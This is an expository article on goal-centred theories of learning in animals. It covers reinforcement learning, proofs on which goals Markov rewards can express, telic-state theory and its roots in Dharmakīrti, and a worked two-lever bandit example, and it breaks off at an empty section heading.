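# Goal-centred formal theories of learning and goal-directed behaviour in animals

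## Reward, goals and states in theories of learning

Formal theories of learning use mathematics to describe how an animal, a person or a machine changes its behaviour with experience. The most influential is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (anything that acts and learns) tries actions, finds out how good or bad the results are, and comes to repeat what worked. Psychologists such as Ivan Pavlov, Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner laid the groundwork by training animals with food and other reinforcers. Applied mathematicians separately developed algorithms that let artificial agents learn good sequences of choices. The encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning* (Collins, 2024) recounts how these two lines of work came together near the end of the twentieth century, when neuroscientists found that the activity of dopamine neurons closely matched a quantity in those algorithms.

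In the standard approach to modelling learning, a researcher first specifies which situations the animal tells apart and which events reward it, then asks how it learns. Goal-centred theories start instead with what the agent wants and try to derive from that which situations it distinguishes, what counts as success and how its behaviour changes. One such theory comes from Nadav Amir and Yael Niv of Princeton University, Angela Langdon of the US National Institute of Mental Health and Stas Tiomkin of Texas Tech University.

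### A rat in a maze

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) includes an example, slightly simplified here, of a rat in a small maze. A corridor runs from the start to a junction. There is a food pellet at the end of the left arm and a drop of water at the end of the right. The rat arrives hungry on some days and thirsty on others.

In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation that the learner distinguishes from others. In the rat's maze, the states are the start, the junction, the left arm and the right arm, and together they form the state representation. In each state the rat can take certain actions, such as running forward or turning left, and a transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward is a single number the learner receives that measures how good the latest event was. A policy is a rule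 that sets the probability of each action based on what has happened so far. For example, a rat that turns left at the junction nine times in ten has a different policy from one that turns left every time.

The agent's objective is to make the total of its future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

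where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state is this expected total, starting from that state. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a hungry rat gets a reward of 1 for the pellet and 0 for everything else. Turning left at the junction is then worth 1. Being at the start, one step further back, is worth 0.9, provided the rat goes on to turn left.

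A new rat knows none of this. In the simplest algorithms it keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and corrects that estimate by a fraction of its surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which dopamine activity appeared to match. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the first pellet raises the estimate for "left" from 0 to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After about forty pellets, the estimate is close to 1.

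When the rat arrives thirsty, its estimate for "left" is still close to 1, although a pellet is now worth little to it. An algorithm of this kind needs several disappointing trips down the left arm before the estimate falls. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) addresses this problem by splitting reward into the outcome, such as a pellet, and the outcome's utility, which is how desirable it is to the animal given what the animal currently lacks. Most work on reinforcement learning merges the two into one function from states to rewards. A learner that keeps them separate and has a map of the maze can predict that left leads to a pellet, which it doesn't currently value, and turn right instead. Researchers call this model-based learning, and they call learning from stored values model-free. Looking ahead takes more computation, because the number of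 paths doubles with every two-way junction, and a maze with ten in a row has 1,024 paths. Stored values avoid that search but are out of date when the rat's needs change.

Hunger and thirst are not in themselves a problem for reinforcement learning. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities, and on that view thirst replaces one mapping with another.

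Using a single number to measure success rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues credit the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton and show that it holds only for goals that meet certain conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax this assumption and two others. The hypothesis concerns what rewards can express. Even if it held for every goal, it would not explain where an animal's rewards come from, which is at least as important for a theory of animals.

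### What the modeller supplies

Engineers who train an agent to play chess usually give it a state representation that covers the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether the king or rook has moved (which affects castling). They also set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An experimenter who models the rat makes much the same choices for it. Collins observes that cognitive scientists typically take the states, actions and rewards for granted and that AI researchers define them in advance, although different choices are certain to produce very different behaviour.

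In the maze, the choice of states can determine whether the rat learns which way to turn. Suppose the rat is hungry on a random half of its runs and thirsty on the other half, and receives a reward of 1 for whatever it needs and 0 otherwise. If the states represent only places, left and right turns are each rewarded half the time, so both value estimates settle around 0.5 and the model-free rat can do no better than chance. If the modeller splits the junction into two states, "junction, hungry" and "junction, thirsty", the same learning rule soon produces a rat that turns the right way on nearly every run. The improvement comes entirely from the modeller's decision that thirst matters and that, say, the brightness of the room does not, and the learning rule does not explain that decision.

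The rules of chess determine what a chess program's states should include. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon argue that living agents typically have no such ground truth. A person trying to cross a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and what the pedestrian signal shows. If the same person is trying to hail a taxi on that road, they need to know which approaching vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. An experimenter also cannot be sure that an animal divides up a task the way the experimenter does.

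Rewards raise a parallel difficulty, which Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call the "reward paradox". A video game awards points, but nothing in a natural environment assigns a number to what an animal has just done. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. A common answer is that evolution built in the reward function. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for basic drives such as hunger and fatigue. They also consider treating bodily needs as part of the environment, which is in effect what "junction, thirsty" does. They find this much less convincing for a hamburger offered to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam, because moral attitudes and moods are hard to describe as features of the outside world. The evolutionary answer seems good enough for a rat choosing between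 food and water, but weaker for a person who spends a weekend on a puzzle.

### The case for starting from goals

Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, developed these complaints into a research programme. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (2023), they argue that goals affect every component of reinforcement learning, and they illustrate this with two skiers on the same slope. One wants to find a friend and the other wants to win a slalom race. They see much the same scene, but different parts of it stand out to each, so their states differ. Their actions differ too, because the first skier considers ways of reaching the friend by the shortest path, while the second considers ways of passing the gates in the correct direction. Reaching the friend counts as a reward for the first skier, and a fast finish does for the second. Molinaro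 and Collins support each of these claims by reviewing brain recordings and human experiments.

They then argue that goals shape the states, actions and rewards that the standard theory uses to describe learning. A theory that takes the goal as given therefore leaves out something that determines what the agent learns, so they conclude that a complete theory must explain how agents choose their goals.

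The last step of the argument needs more support. Physicists predict the path of a ball without explaining who threw it, and an experimenter who has kept a rat from water for a day has good grounds for treating its goal as known. A defender of the standard theory could also add the current goal to the state representation, as in the split junction above. That works as long as someone can list the possible goals beforehand. The argument holds when nobody can, or when goals change without the researcher noticing. Molinaro and Collins point out that most studies train or instruct participants to pursue the experimenter's objective, and that they ignore the goals participants already have, which makes it hard to know how often either happens.

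Molinaro and Collins suggest treating the choice of a goal like any other choice between options of different value. Someone might set out to become a doctor because of the expected salary, because a parent is one, because learning about the body brings progress at a satisfying pace, or for no particular reason. They acknowledge that this account is circular, since the value of a goal depends on rewards and what is rewarding depends on the goal. They think the circularity may be a real feature of minds that could help explain how interests deepen over time and how drug-seeking takes hold. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon call the same circularity vicious. It seems harmless only if something outside the circle anchors it, and Molinaro and Collins allow for this by tying the value of some goals to innate bodily needs.

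Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, present their work as a step towards the theory that Molinaro and Collins asked for. Applied to the rat, such a theory has to deliver at least:

- a definition of a goal that is exact enough to calculate with;
- an account of how the goal shapes the state representation, so that it follows from the rat's hunger, and not from a modeller's good sense, which differences between runs matter;
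- a learning rule, by which a rat with that goal gets better at reaching the pellet;
- an account of where goals come from, including goals less obvious than food and water;
- a way to tell which goal an animal has, given that a rat cannot be asked.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Much of the disagreement in this field starts with the meaning of "goal". For Molinaro and Collins, a goal is the agent's representation of a future state that it is motivated to bring about, such as being at the end of the left arm of a maze with a pellet. This is close to everyday usage and resembles the definition in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a goal is a subset of the possible future states. Under this definition, one has to specify the states before specifying a goal.

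Amir, Niv and Langdon want to derive states from goals, so they need to define goals without mentioning states. They start with experiences, defined as finite sequences of observations and actions, such as "junction, turn left, pellet". A rat's policy and its maze together determine the probability of each possible experience, and these probabilities form an experience distribution. A goal is a preference ordering over experience distributions. For any two of them, it specifies which is at least as good as the other. A hungry rat's goal might rank a distribution in which 90 per cent of runs end at the pellet above one in which only half do. Distributions that a goal ranks equally form a single class, called a telic state.

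A desired future state fits this scheme as a special case, since one can rank distributions by how likely they make that state. The ordering can also express preferences that no end state captures. In an example from Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, musicians may care about the pattern that runs through a whole piece, not only about reaching the last note.

Animal psychologists use the word "goal" in yet another way, to label a kind of action. A goal-directed action depends on the animal's knowledge of the outcome and on the outcome's current value, whereas circumstances trigger a habit, and the animal does not adjust it when the outcome loses value. The standard test is to reduce the animal's desire for the outcome, for example by feeding a rat until it is full, and see whether it still performs the action that earned the food. Daw and colleagues identify goal-directed action with model-based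 learning and habit with model-free learning, though Collins reports growing evidence that this pairing does not separate the underlying processes well.

An animal's behaviour can fit one of these meanings but not another. Suppose long training has made the rat's left turn a habit. A preference ordering with pellets at the top describes its runs very well. Yet if the rat still turns left when it is full, a psychologist will deny that the turn is goal-directed. A preference ordering can therefore fit an animal's behaviour without showing that the animal acts for a goal in the psychologist's sense.

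### Comparing distributions with KL divergence

If a goal ranks experience distributions, a learning rule needs some measure of how far the rat's present distribution is from a better one. Amir and his co-authors use the KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. For two distributions P and Q over experiences h it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) × ln [P(h) / Q(h)]

where the sum runs over all experiences. With the natural logarithm the result is in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

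Let the maze allow only two experiences, a left run and a right run. The rat currently turns left half the time, which gives Q = (0.5, 0.5). A hungry rat would do better with P = (0.9, 0.1). Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

or about 0.53 bits. If practice brings the rat to 80 per cent left turns, the divergence from the same target drops to 0.037 nats, and at 90 per cent it is zero. The order of the two distributions matters: swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.511 nats. Amir, Niv and Langdon put the target first and the distribution from the current policy second.

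*Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) interprets this divergence using Sanov's theorem, a result in probability. The present policy becomes less likely to produce a record like the target by luck as runs accumulate, and the divergence sets how fast that probability falls. A rat that turns left at random half the time has about a 1.1 per cent chance of at least nine left turns in ten runs. Its chance of at least eighteen in twenty is about 0.02 per cent, some 53 times smaller. The divergence of 0.368 predicts a fall by a factor of about 40 for every ten extra runs, and the match improves as the number of runs grows. If the rat never turns left, Q gives the left run a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite, because the policy cannot produce a record with a left turn in it.

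## What mathematical proofs show about expressing goals as rewards

If the reward hypothesis holds for animals, anything a goal-based theory can describe can also be described with a suitable reward. Whether the hypothesis holds depends partly on which kinds of reward are allowed. Most models use a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. For example, a reward of 1 for every pellet a rat gets is Markov. If the rat must have drunk earlier for a pellet to earn that reward, the reward is Markov only if the state records whether the rat has drunk.

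Some goals are easy to express as rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, as long as the policy picks a definite action in each state. The reward only needs to be 1 for the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others. Problems arise when a goal makes several policies equally acceptable, or when it also ranks the unacceptable ones.

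### A goal that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments with finitely many states and actions, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value at the start than every other policy.

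A small example shows why. An environment alternates between two states, X and Y, whatever the agent does. In each state the agent presses a left or a right lever, and the goal is to take the same action in both. Of the four possible policies, LL (left in X, left in Y) and RR are acceptable, while LR and RL are not. For an agent that starts in X and takes action a there and action b in Y, the value is

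V(ab) = r(X,a) + γr(Y,b) + γ²r(X,a) + γ³r(Y,b) + …

This is an X part, which depends only on a, plus a Y part, which depends only on b. LL and RR together contain the X part for left, the X part for right, the Y part for left and the Y part for right. So do LR and RL together. Therefore

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If both good policies (LL and RR) were worth more than both bad ones (LR and RL), the values of the good pair would add up to more than those of the bad pair. Suppose each left press earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Then LL is worth 10, LR about 5.26, RL about 4.74 and RR 0, so each pair adds up to 10. Rewarding right presses would raise the value of RR, but it would also raise the values of LR and RL.

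A reward that depends on the agent's previous action solves the problem. If the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise, LL and RR each have a value of 9, while LR and RL have a value of 0.

Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states, and report that no Markov reward can express it for any discount factor or transition function. With any Markov reward, an agent can get from any policy to a best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the value ever falling. In the same-action task, going from RR to LL this way means passing through LR or RL, which must then be at least as good as RR. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid must keep moving in one direction, no matter which.

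The theorem establishes that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. In an environment with a single state, a policy is just one action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action can express any set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible ones fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to what animals want, though, and a reward can easily express a hungry rat's goal of reaching the pellet.

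Two further results in the paper matter for the idea that evolution built in an animal's rewards. The encouraging one is that an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists. The less encouraging one is that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Evolution cannot fit a new reward to every maze a rat enters, so an inherited reward could fail to express a task across mazes even if a different reward could express it in each one.

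### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues wanted an exact boundary between the goals that rewards can express and those they cannot. Their goals are the preference orderings over experience distributions that *Learning telic-controllable state representations* borrows for telic states. They prove that a Markov reward can express such an ordering if and only if the ordering meets five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. For any experience distributions A, B and C:

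- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: the agent ranks A and B the same way after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ordering, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
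- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two experiences multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

An ordering contains no numbers, but Bowling and colleagues derive the strength of a preference from how the agent ranks mixtures. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if the agent is indifferent between a coin flip that gives A or D and one that gives B or C.

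The first four axioms guarantee a utility u for each experience, such that the agent prefers whichever distribution has the higher average utility. The fifth lets u break up into rewards, one event at a time:

u(event, then h) = reward for the event + γ(event) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the experience. The discount factor may differ from one event to the next, which makes the theorem more general than a version with a fixed γ.

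The alternating goal violates only the fifth axiom. The agent prefers left in Y after a left press in X, and right in Y after a right press in X, so the earlier press reverses its preference. Under that axiom, an earlier event can only shrink a preference or leave it unchanged, because the event's factor is never negative.

One of the failures in the 2021 paper does not point to a goal of this kind, because the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start, since both policies produce the same experiences and a preference over experiences cannot distinguish them.

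### Restoring the reward with memory

A defender of rewards can reply that the alternating example defines its states wrongly. Splitting X into "X after left" and "X after right", and Y in the same way, makes the reward for repeating an action Markov. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. This reward becomes Markov once the state records whether a request is outstanding.

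Bowling and colleagues show that, for any goal that meets the first four axioms, the agent can be rewarded after each event by the amount that event changed the utility u, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole experience. Suppose a rat prefers five certain pellets to an even chance of eleven or none, and the pellets arrive one by one. If n pellets have a utility of √n, five have a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66, which matches the rat's preference. The first pellet must then give a reward of 1 and the sixth only 0.21, so the reward depends on how many pellets the rat has already had. In general, the reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues concede that an agent with limited computing power might be unable to calculate it.

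Another solution is to use several rewards at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a Markov reward with enough separate components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the alternating environment without discounting, one score could count left presses in X minus left presses in Y, and a second could count the reverse. Only LL and RR keep both scores from falling below zero.

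Amir and colleagues reply by drawing on a philosophical argument that people's values are present in their state representations as well as in their reward functions. The alternating example supports their reply. The last action does not affect what happens next, because Y follows X regardless. As with thirst at the junction, a modeller's only reason to add the last action to the state is the goal.

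Their own example is an animal that must visit a series of places, each within a certain time of the one before, to obtain a pellet. They expect a Markov representation of this task to grow exponentially with the number of places, since it needs a marker for each place and a timer for each interval. With twenty places, the markers alone have more than a million combinations. A modeller who knows the required order could instead use just one timer and a counter running from 0 to 20. This supports the rejoinder, because only someone who knows the goal can build the compact version.

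The defender can also point to the algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, which use records of rewarded and unrewarded runs to learn what information the state must include, so nobody has to add the outstanding coffee request by hand. But whatever gives the reward at the right moments must still keep track of the request.

For goals that meet the first four axioms, a preference ordering and a reward with enough memory rank experiences in the same way, so the dispute is about which comes first in an explanation. The modeller must still explain the starting point, whether that is the ordering or the states and reward values. Amir and colleagues add that even a reward tailored to fit a goal may not explain why an agent pursues that goal, but the same objection applies to a tailored ordering.

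### Goals that memory cannot rescue

If a goal violates one of the first four axioms, no amount of memory makes it expressible as a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons to expect such goals. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may be impossible to compare, but completeness requires that all options be comparable. The choices in the Allais paradox also violate independence. In one version, a person prefers a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75 per cent chance of nothing mixed into each, so independence does not allow the person's preference to switch.

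Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. People who make the Allais choices may be pursuing an orderly goal badly. This defence is fair for a person who wants to revise the choice on reflection, but it is harder to apply to a rat, because the rat's choices are most of the evidence about what it wants.

Whether a reward can express a goal involving both food and water can depend on exactly how the goal is worded. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose that a rat makes ten runs in the maze. It can get ten pellets and no water, ten drops of water and no pellets, or about five of each if it turns at random. Any weighted sum scores the random policy halfway between the other two, so the random policy can never score higher than both. But a rat that wants as much as possible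 of whichever it gets less of will rank the random policy first.

If the goal concerns the average amounts of food and water, it violates the independence axiom and no reward can express it, because the rat is indifferent between all food and all water but prefers an even mixture to either. If the goal instead concerns what the rat gets on those ten runs, it violates only the fifth axiom, and a reward that depends on the running count of pellets and drops can express it. The second reading seems closer to biology, since a rat's dehydration depends on how much it drinks, not on an average. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise accepts that having several bodily drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them into a single number. It attributes the difficulty to the form that a drive takes.

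Preference orderings also cannot express some goals without knowledge of the environment. Skalse and Abate consider instructions such as always being able to return to the start, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An ordering of experiences can capture this instruction only if someone already knows which places allow a return. Bowling and colleagues define goals without mentioning the environment, so their definition does not include this knowledge.

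### A best policy without a reward

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) proves that an agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward function expresses its goal. The result applies to runs of limited length with finitely many observations and actions. If the preference ordering is complete, transitive and consistent, there is a policy that is best at the start and remains best at every point the agent could reach.

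Consistency is a weaker form of independence. It allows mixing C into both A and B to turn a preference into indifference, but not to reverse it. The first example involves an unacceptable risk, such as a cat in the rat's maze. The rat prefers any policy with no chance of meeting the cat to any policy with some chance. It ranks the safe policies by how much food they yield, and the others only by the probability of meeting the cat. The rat prefers three safe pellets to one, but is indifferent between them once each option carries a 1 per cent chance of meeting the cat. Independence fails, so no reward can express the goal, even one with perfect memory. Consistency holds, and the rat still has a best policy.

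Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee that a goal can be expressed as a reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a goal for which an agent planning at the start should avoid a certain later action, but should take that action once the time comes, so no policy is best at both moments.

Their second example gives one objective strict priority and uses another only to break ties. If a rat put safety first in this way, no amount of food would make up for the slightest extra danger, which violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies such goals and finds that, if the preferences do not depend on the past, the best policy needs only the present state. An ordinary reward can also come very close to strict priority. When a rat chooses among a few fixed routes, a large enough penalty for danger ranks them exactly as strict priority does, so an observer could not tell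 the two apart. The proof that no reward fits depends on the rat being able to make the difference in danger as small as it likes.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) organises these results using the linguistic distinction between form and meaning. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, the paper treats reward as the form of a goal and preference over policies as its meaning. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies.

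Other changes of form can alter the best policy even though they look harmless. Suppose an experimenter wants to encourage the hungry rat by adding a bonus of 0.5 each time it reaches the junction. With γ at 0.9, running from the start to the pellet, where the run ends, is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, but shuttling between the start and the junction for ever is worth about 2.6. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on how to avoid this. If arriving at the junction adds 0.45 and leaving it in any direction deducts 0.5, the two cancel after discounting, and the best policy stays the same.

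The theorems about rewards concern which meanings a given form can express. Abel and Ho list other forms, including logical formulas, strict priorities and programs that produce rewards. Several can express more than Markov rewards can, but Markov rewards have the advantage that an agent can compute values from them step by step. Abel and Ho also paraphrase the 2021 theorem as covering every finite environment, but the single-state case shows that this is too strong.

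Form also matters when an agent combines goals. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can have the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or the goal of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal bends towards its small cheese. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. If the rat alternates between the routes from run to run, it gets only one small cheese each time. If it combines the goals before planning, it finds a route that collects all three cheeses.

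A rat that stored only its two good routes would have no route to follow when it wanted all the cheese, while a rat that stored what it wanted could work out a new one. Until then, the two rats would have behaved identically. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory should begin with the form of a goal or with its meaning, but the example suggests that an experimenter who wants to learn about the form has to give the animal a new combination of goals, because its practised behaviour is consistent with either form.

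## The telic-state theory: how a goal defines states and guides learning

Telic-state theory starts from a preference ordering, which in Abel and Ho's terms is the meaning of a goal. A learner needs a set of states and a way to improve, and the theory has to derive both from this ordering. Amir and colleagues presented a first version at a workshop in 2023, extended it in 2024 and published a broader statement in 2025, with little change to the definitions.

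### From experiences to telic states

Write an experience h as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, with observations and actions alternating. Its probability is the product of the policy's probability π for each action and the environment's probability e for each observation:

P(h) = e(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …

Suppose the rat turns left at the junction nine times in ten, and the experimenter leaves a pellet in the left arm on four days out of five. The experience "junction, turn left, pellet" then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rat can change the 0.9 but not the 0.8, because the theory treats the environment as fixed.

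All the experience distributions that are equally desirable under a goal form one telic state (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose). The set of all telic states is the agent's state representation for that goal.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a walk from home to a nearby park, with six possible routes. If the walker only wants to get to the park, all six are equally good and belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states, those that pass her favourite café and those that don't. The streets are the same in both cases, but the change in goal changes which differences between routes she needs to notice.

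The example sorts single routes for simplicity, but the full theory sorts distributions. Suppose that two of the six routes pass the café and the walker picks a route by rolling a die, so she gets coffee a third of the time. If her goal ranks distributions by the probability of coffee followed by the park, her way of choosing belongs to a telic state between the two groups, along with every other way of choosing that gives a one-in-three chance. There is now a telic state for every probability from 0 to 1. Amir and colleagues suggest specifying goals in general by naming a set of desirable experiences, such as all the paths that reach the exit of a maze, and preferring whichever distribution makes that set more probable.

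In reinforcement learning, a state can be a single point in a run, such as the junction, while a telic state describes how well a whole way of behaving serves the goal. Two rats with the same chance of reaching the pellet are in the same telic state, even if one keeps to the wall and the other runs down the middle. The same experience can also belong to different telic states under different goals. A run that ends at the pellet ranks high when the rat is hungry and low when it is thirsty. Amir and colleagues use this to reinterpret some of the variability in animal behaviour. An animal that responds differently to the same stimulus may have switched goals, for instance from working at the task to resting, whereas standard models often treat the difference as noise or error.

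### Dharmakīrti's account of concepts

The idea that purposes create categories comes from Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher. Scholars debate whether he lived in the sixth or the seventh century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011). He held that only particular, momentary things are real, such as this patch of blue at this instant, and that general kinds such as blueness are fictions, though thought and language need them. He therefore had to explain why people group some things together and not others when no two things share a common nature.

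One of Dharmakīrti's examples, which Thompson (2023) explains in *What's in a Concept?*, is a group of medicinal plants that each reduce fever in their own way and share no single intrinsic property. People care about the effect, so they ignore the differences and call all of the plants by one name. The plants have in common only that they differ from everything that fails to reduce fever. Dharmakīrti's theory of concepts is called *apoha*, or exclusion, after this operation.

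Amir and colleagues give the example of a thirsty person who counts several different objects as cups because they could drink from any of them. They propose treating a state representation as the computational counterpart of this kind of concept, which groups things by whether they serve a goal. For example, the differences between routes don't matter to someone who only wants to reach the park.

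Some specialists support this reading. Thompson describes Dharmakīrti's concepts as equivalence classes that people form while trying to obtain what they want and avoid what they don't. He adds that Dharmakīrti's commentators attributed concepts to infants and animals, which can recognise things without having words for them. That makes the theory a more natural source for a model of rats than a language-based account of concepts would be. Brody (2020) had also set a precedent for a computational version in *Enaction, Convolution and Conceptualism*, which used ideas from artificial intelligence, including neural networks, to ground Dharmakīrti's concepts in an agent's interaction with its environment.

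For Dharmakīrti, serving one purpose is only part of why things fall under one concept. The plants must actually lower fever, and a person's bodily constitution and past experience also affect which things seem alike. In telic-state theory, information about what things actually cause has to come from the model of the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against reading Dharmakīrti as a simple pragmatist, because he held that a belief must come about in a reliable way, as well as lead someone to what they want, to count as knowledge.

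The two theories differ most in their starting points. Dharmakīrti starts with events that never repeat and tries to explain how anyone comes to treat two of them as the same. Amir and colleagues start with a fixed list of possible observations, such as "pellet", which can recur from run to run, so today's pellet and tomorrow's are the same observation before any goal is specified. Their theory can therefore explain why a rat groups different routes to a pellet together, but it assumes the kind of grouping that Dharmakīrti most wanted to explain.

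### The learning rule

Sorting distributions into telic states does not determine how the rat should change its behaviour. Suppose it is aiming for the telic state S in which 90 per cent of runs reach the pellet. Many distributions meet that description, including some in which the rat takes strange detours, so the rule has to specify which one to aim for.

Sanov's theorem provides a way to choose. If the rat keeps its present policy, its runs might by luck resemble any of these distributions. The resemblance that fades most slowly as runs accumulate soon accounts for nearly all of the remaining probability. It corresponds to the member of S with the smallest KL divergence from what the present policy produces, and that smallest divergence is the telic distance:

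telic distance = min D(P‖Pπ), taken over all distributions P in S

where Pπ is the distribution that the present policy produces. The closest member of S, written P*, is the information projection of Pπ onto S. Now let the number θ describe the policy, for example as the probability of turning left. The agent moves θ a little in the direction that brings its own distribution closer to the projection:

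new θ = old θ − η × (slope of D(P*‖Pπ) with respect to θ)

Here η is a learning rate, like α in the update rule for reward. After each step the agent has a new policy, so it recomputes the projection and repeats. In effect, the rule reinforces what the agent tends to do on the rare occasions when things go as well as it wants.

Amir and colleagues describe this as making the desired telic state as likely as possible, but the theorem is only a guide for the few runs a rat might make in a morning.

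### A worked example with two levers

Amir and colleagues demonstrate the rule on a two-armed bandit, a standard task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay off with different probabilities. If the left lever wins with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.3, an agent that presses left half the time averages 0.5 wins per press. The goal depends only on the expected number of wins, so each win rate is a telic state. Suppose the target is 0.6 wins per press.

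To find the projection, imagine that the agent presses a lever 100 times, over and over, and consider only the lucky batches with 60 wins. Under its present policy, 70 per cent of its wins and 30 per cent of its losses come from the left lever. A typical lucky batch therefore has 42 winning left presses and 12 losing ones, which makes 54 left presses in all. The full projection is:

| Result of one press | Present policy | Projection |
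|---|---|---|
| Left, win | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Left, lose | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Right, win | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Right, lose | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Every winning entry has grown by a factor of 1.2 and every losing entry has shrunk by a factor of 0.8. The telic distance is therefore

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats.

For this task, the slope in the learning rule is the projection's share of right presses divided by the agent's, minus the same ratio for left presses. That makes 0.46/0.5 − 0.54/0.5 = −0.16. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step raises the probability of pressing left from 0.5 to 0.508. If the agent goes all the way to the projection's share of left presses, it presses left with probability 0.54 and earns 0.516 wins per press. That is still well short of 0.6, so it has to project again from its new policy:

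| Full projections made | Probability of left | Wins per press | Telic distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0201 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.516 | 0.0142 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.529 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.557 | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.580 | 0.0008 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0 |

Progress is slow because most of the improvement in the projection comes from luck. In the projected distribution, the left lever wins on 78 per cent of presses and the right lever on 39 per cent. Both rates are higher than the levers' true rates, so no policy can produce that distribution. The closest one that a policy can produce, with a 0.75 probability of pressing left, is 0.131 nats away, more than six times the telic distance. The telic distance correctly measures how quickly a lucky streak becomes improbable, but it can badly understate how much the agent has to change its behaviour.

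With this rule, the agent also cannot learn to use an action that it never takes. If the agent always presses right, every lucky batch contains only right presses, and the projection leaves the probability of left at zero. The telic distance then stays at 0.192 nats. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, which is why its algorithms usually make the agent try other actions now and then.

### Does the rule produce probability matching?

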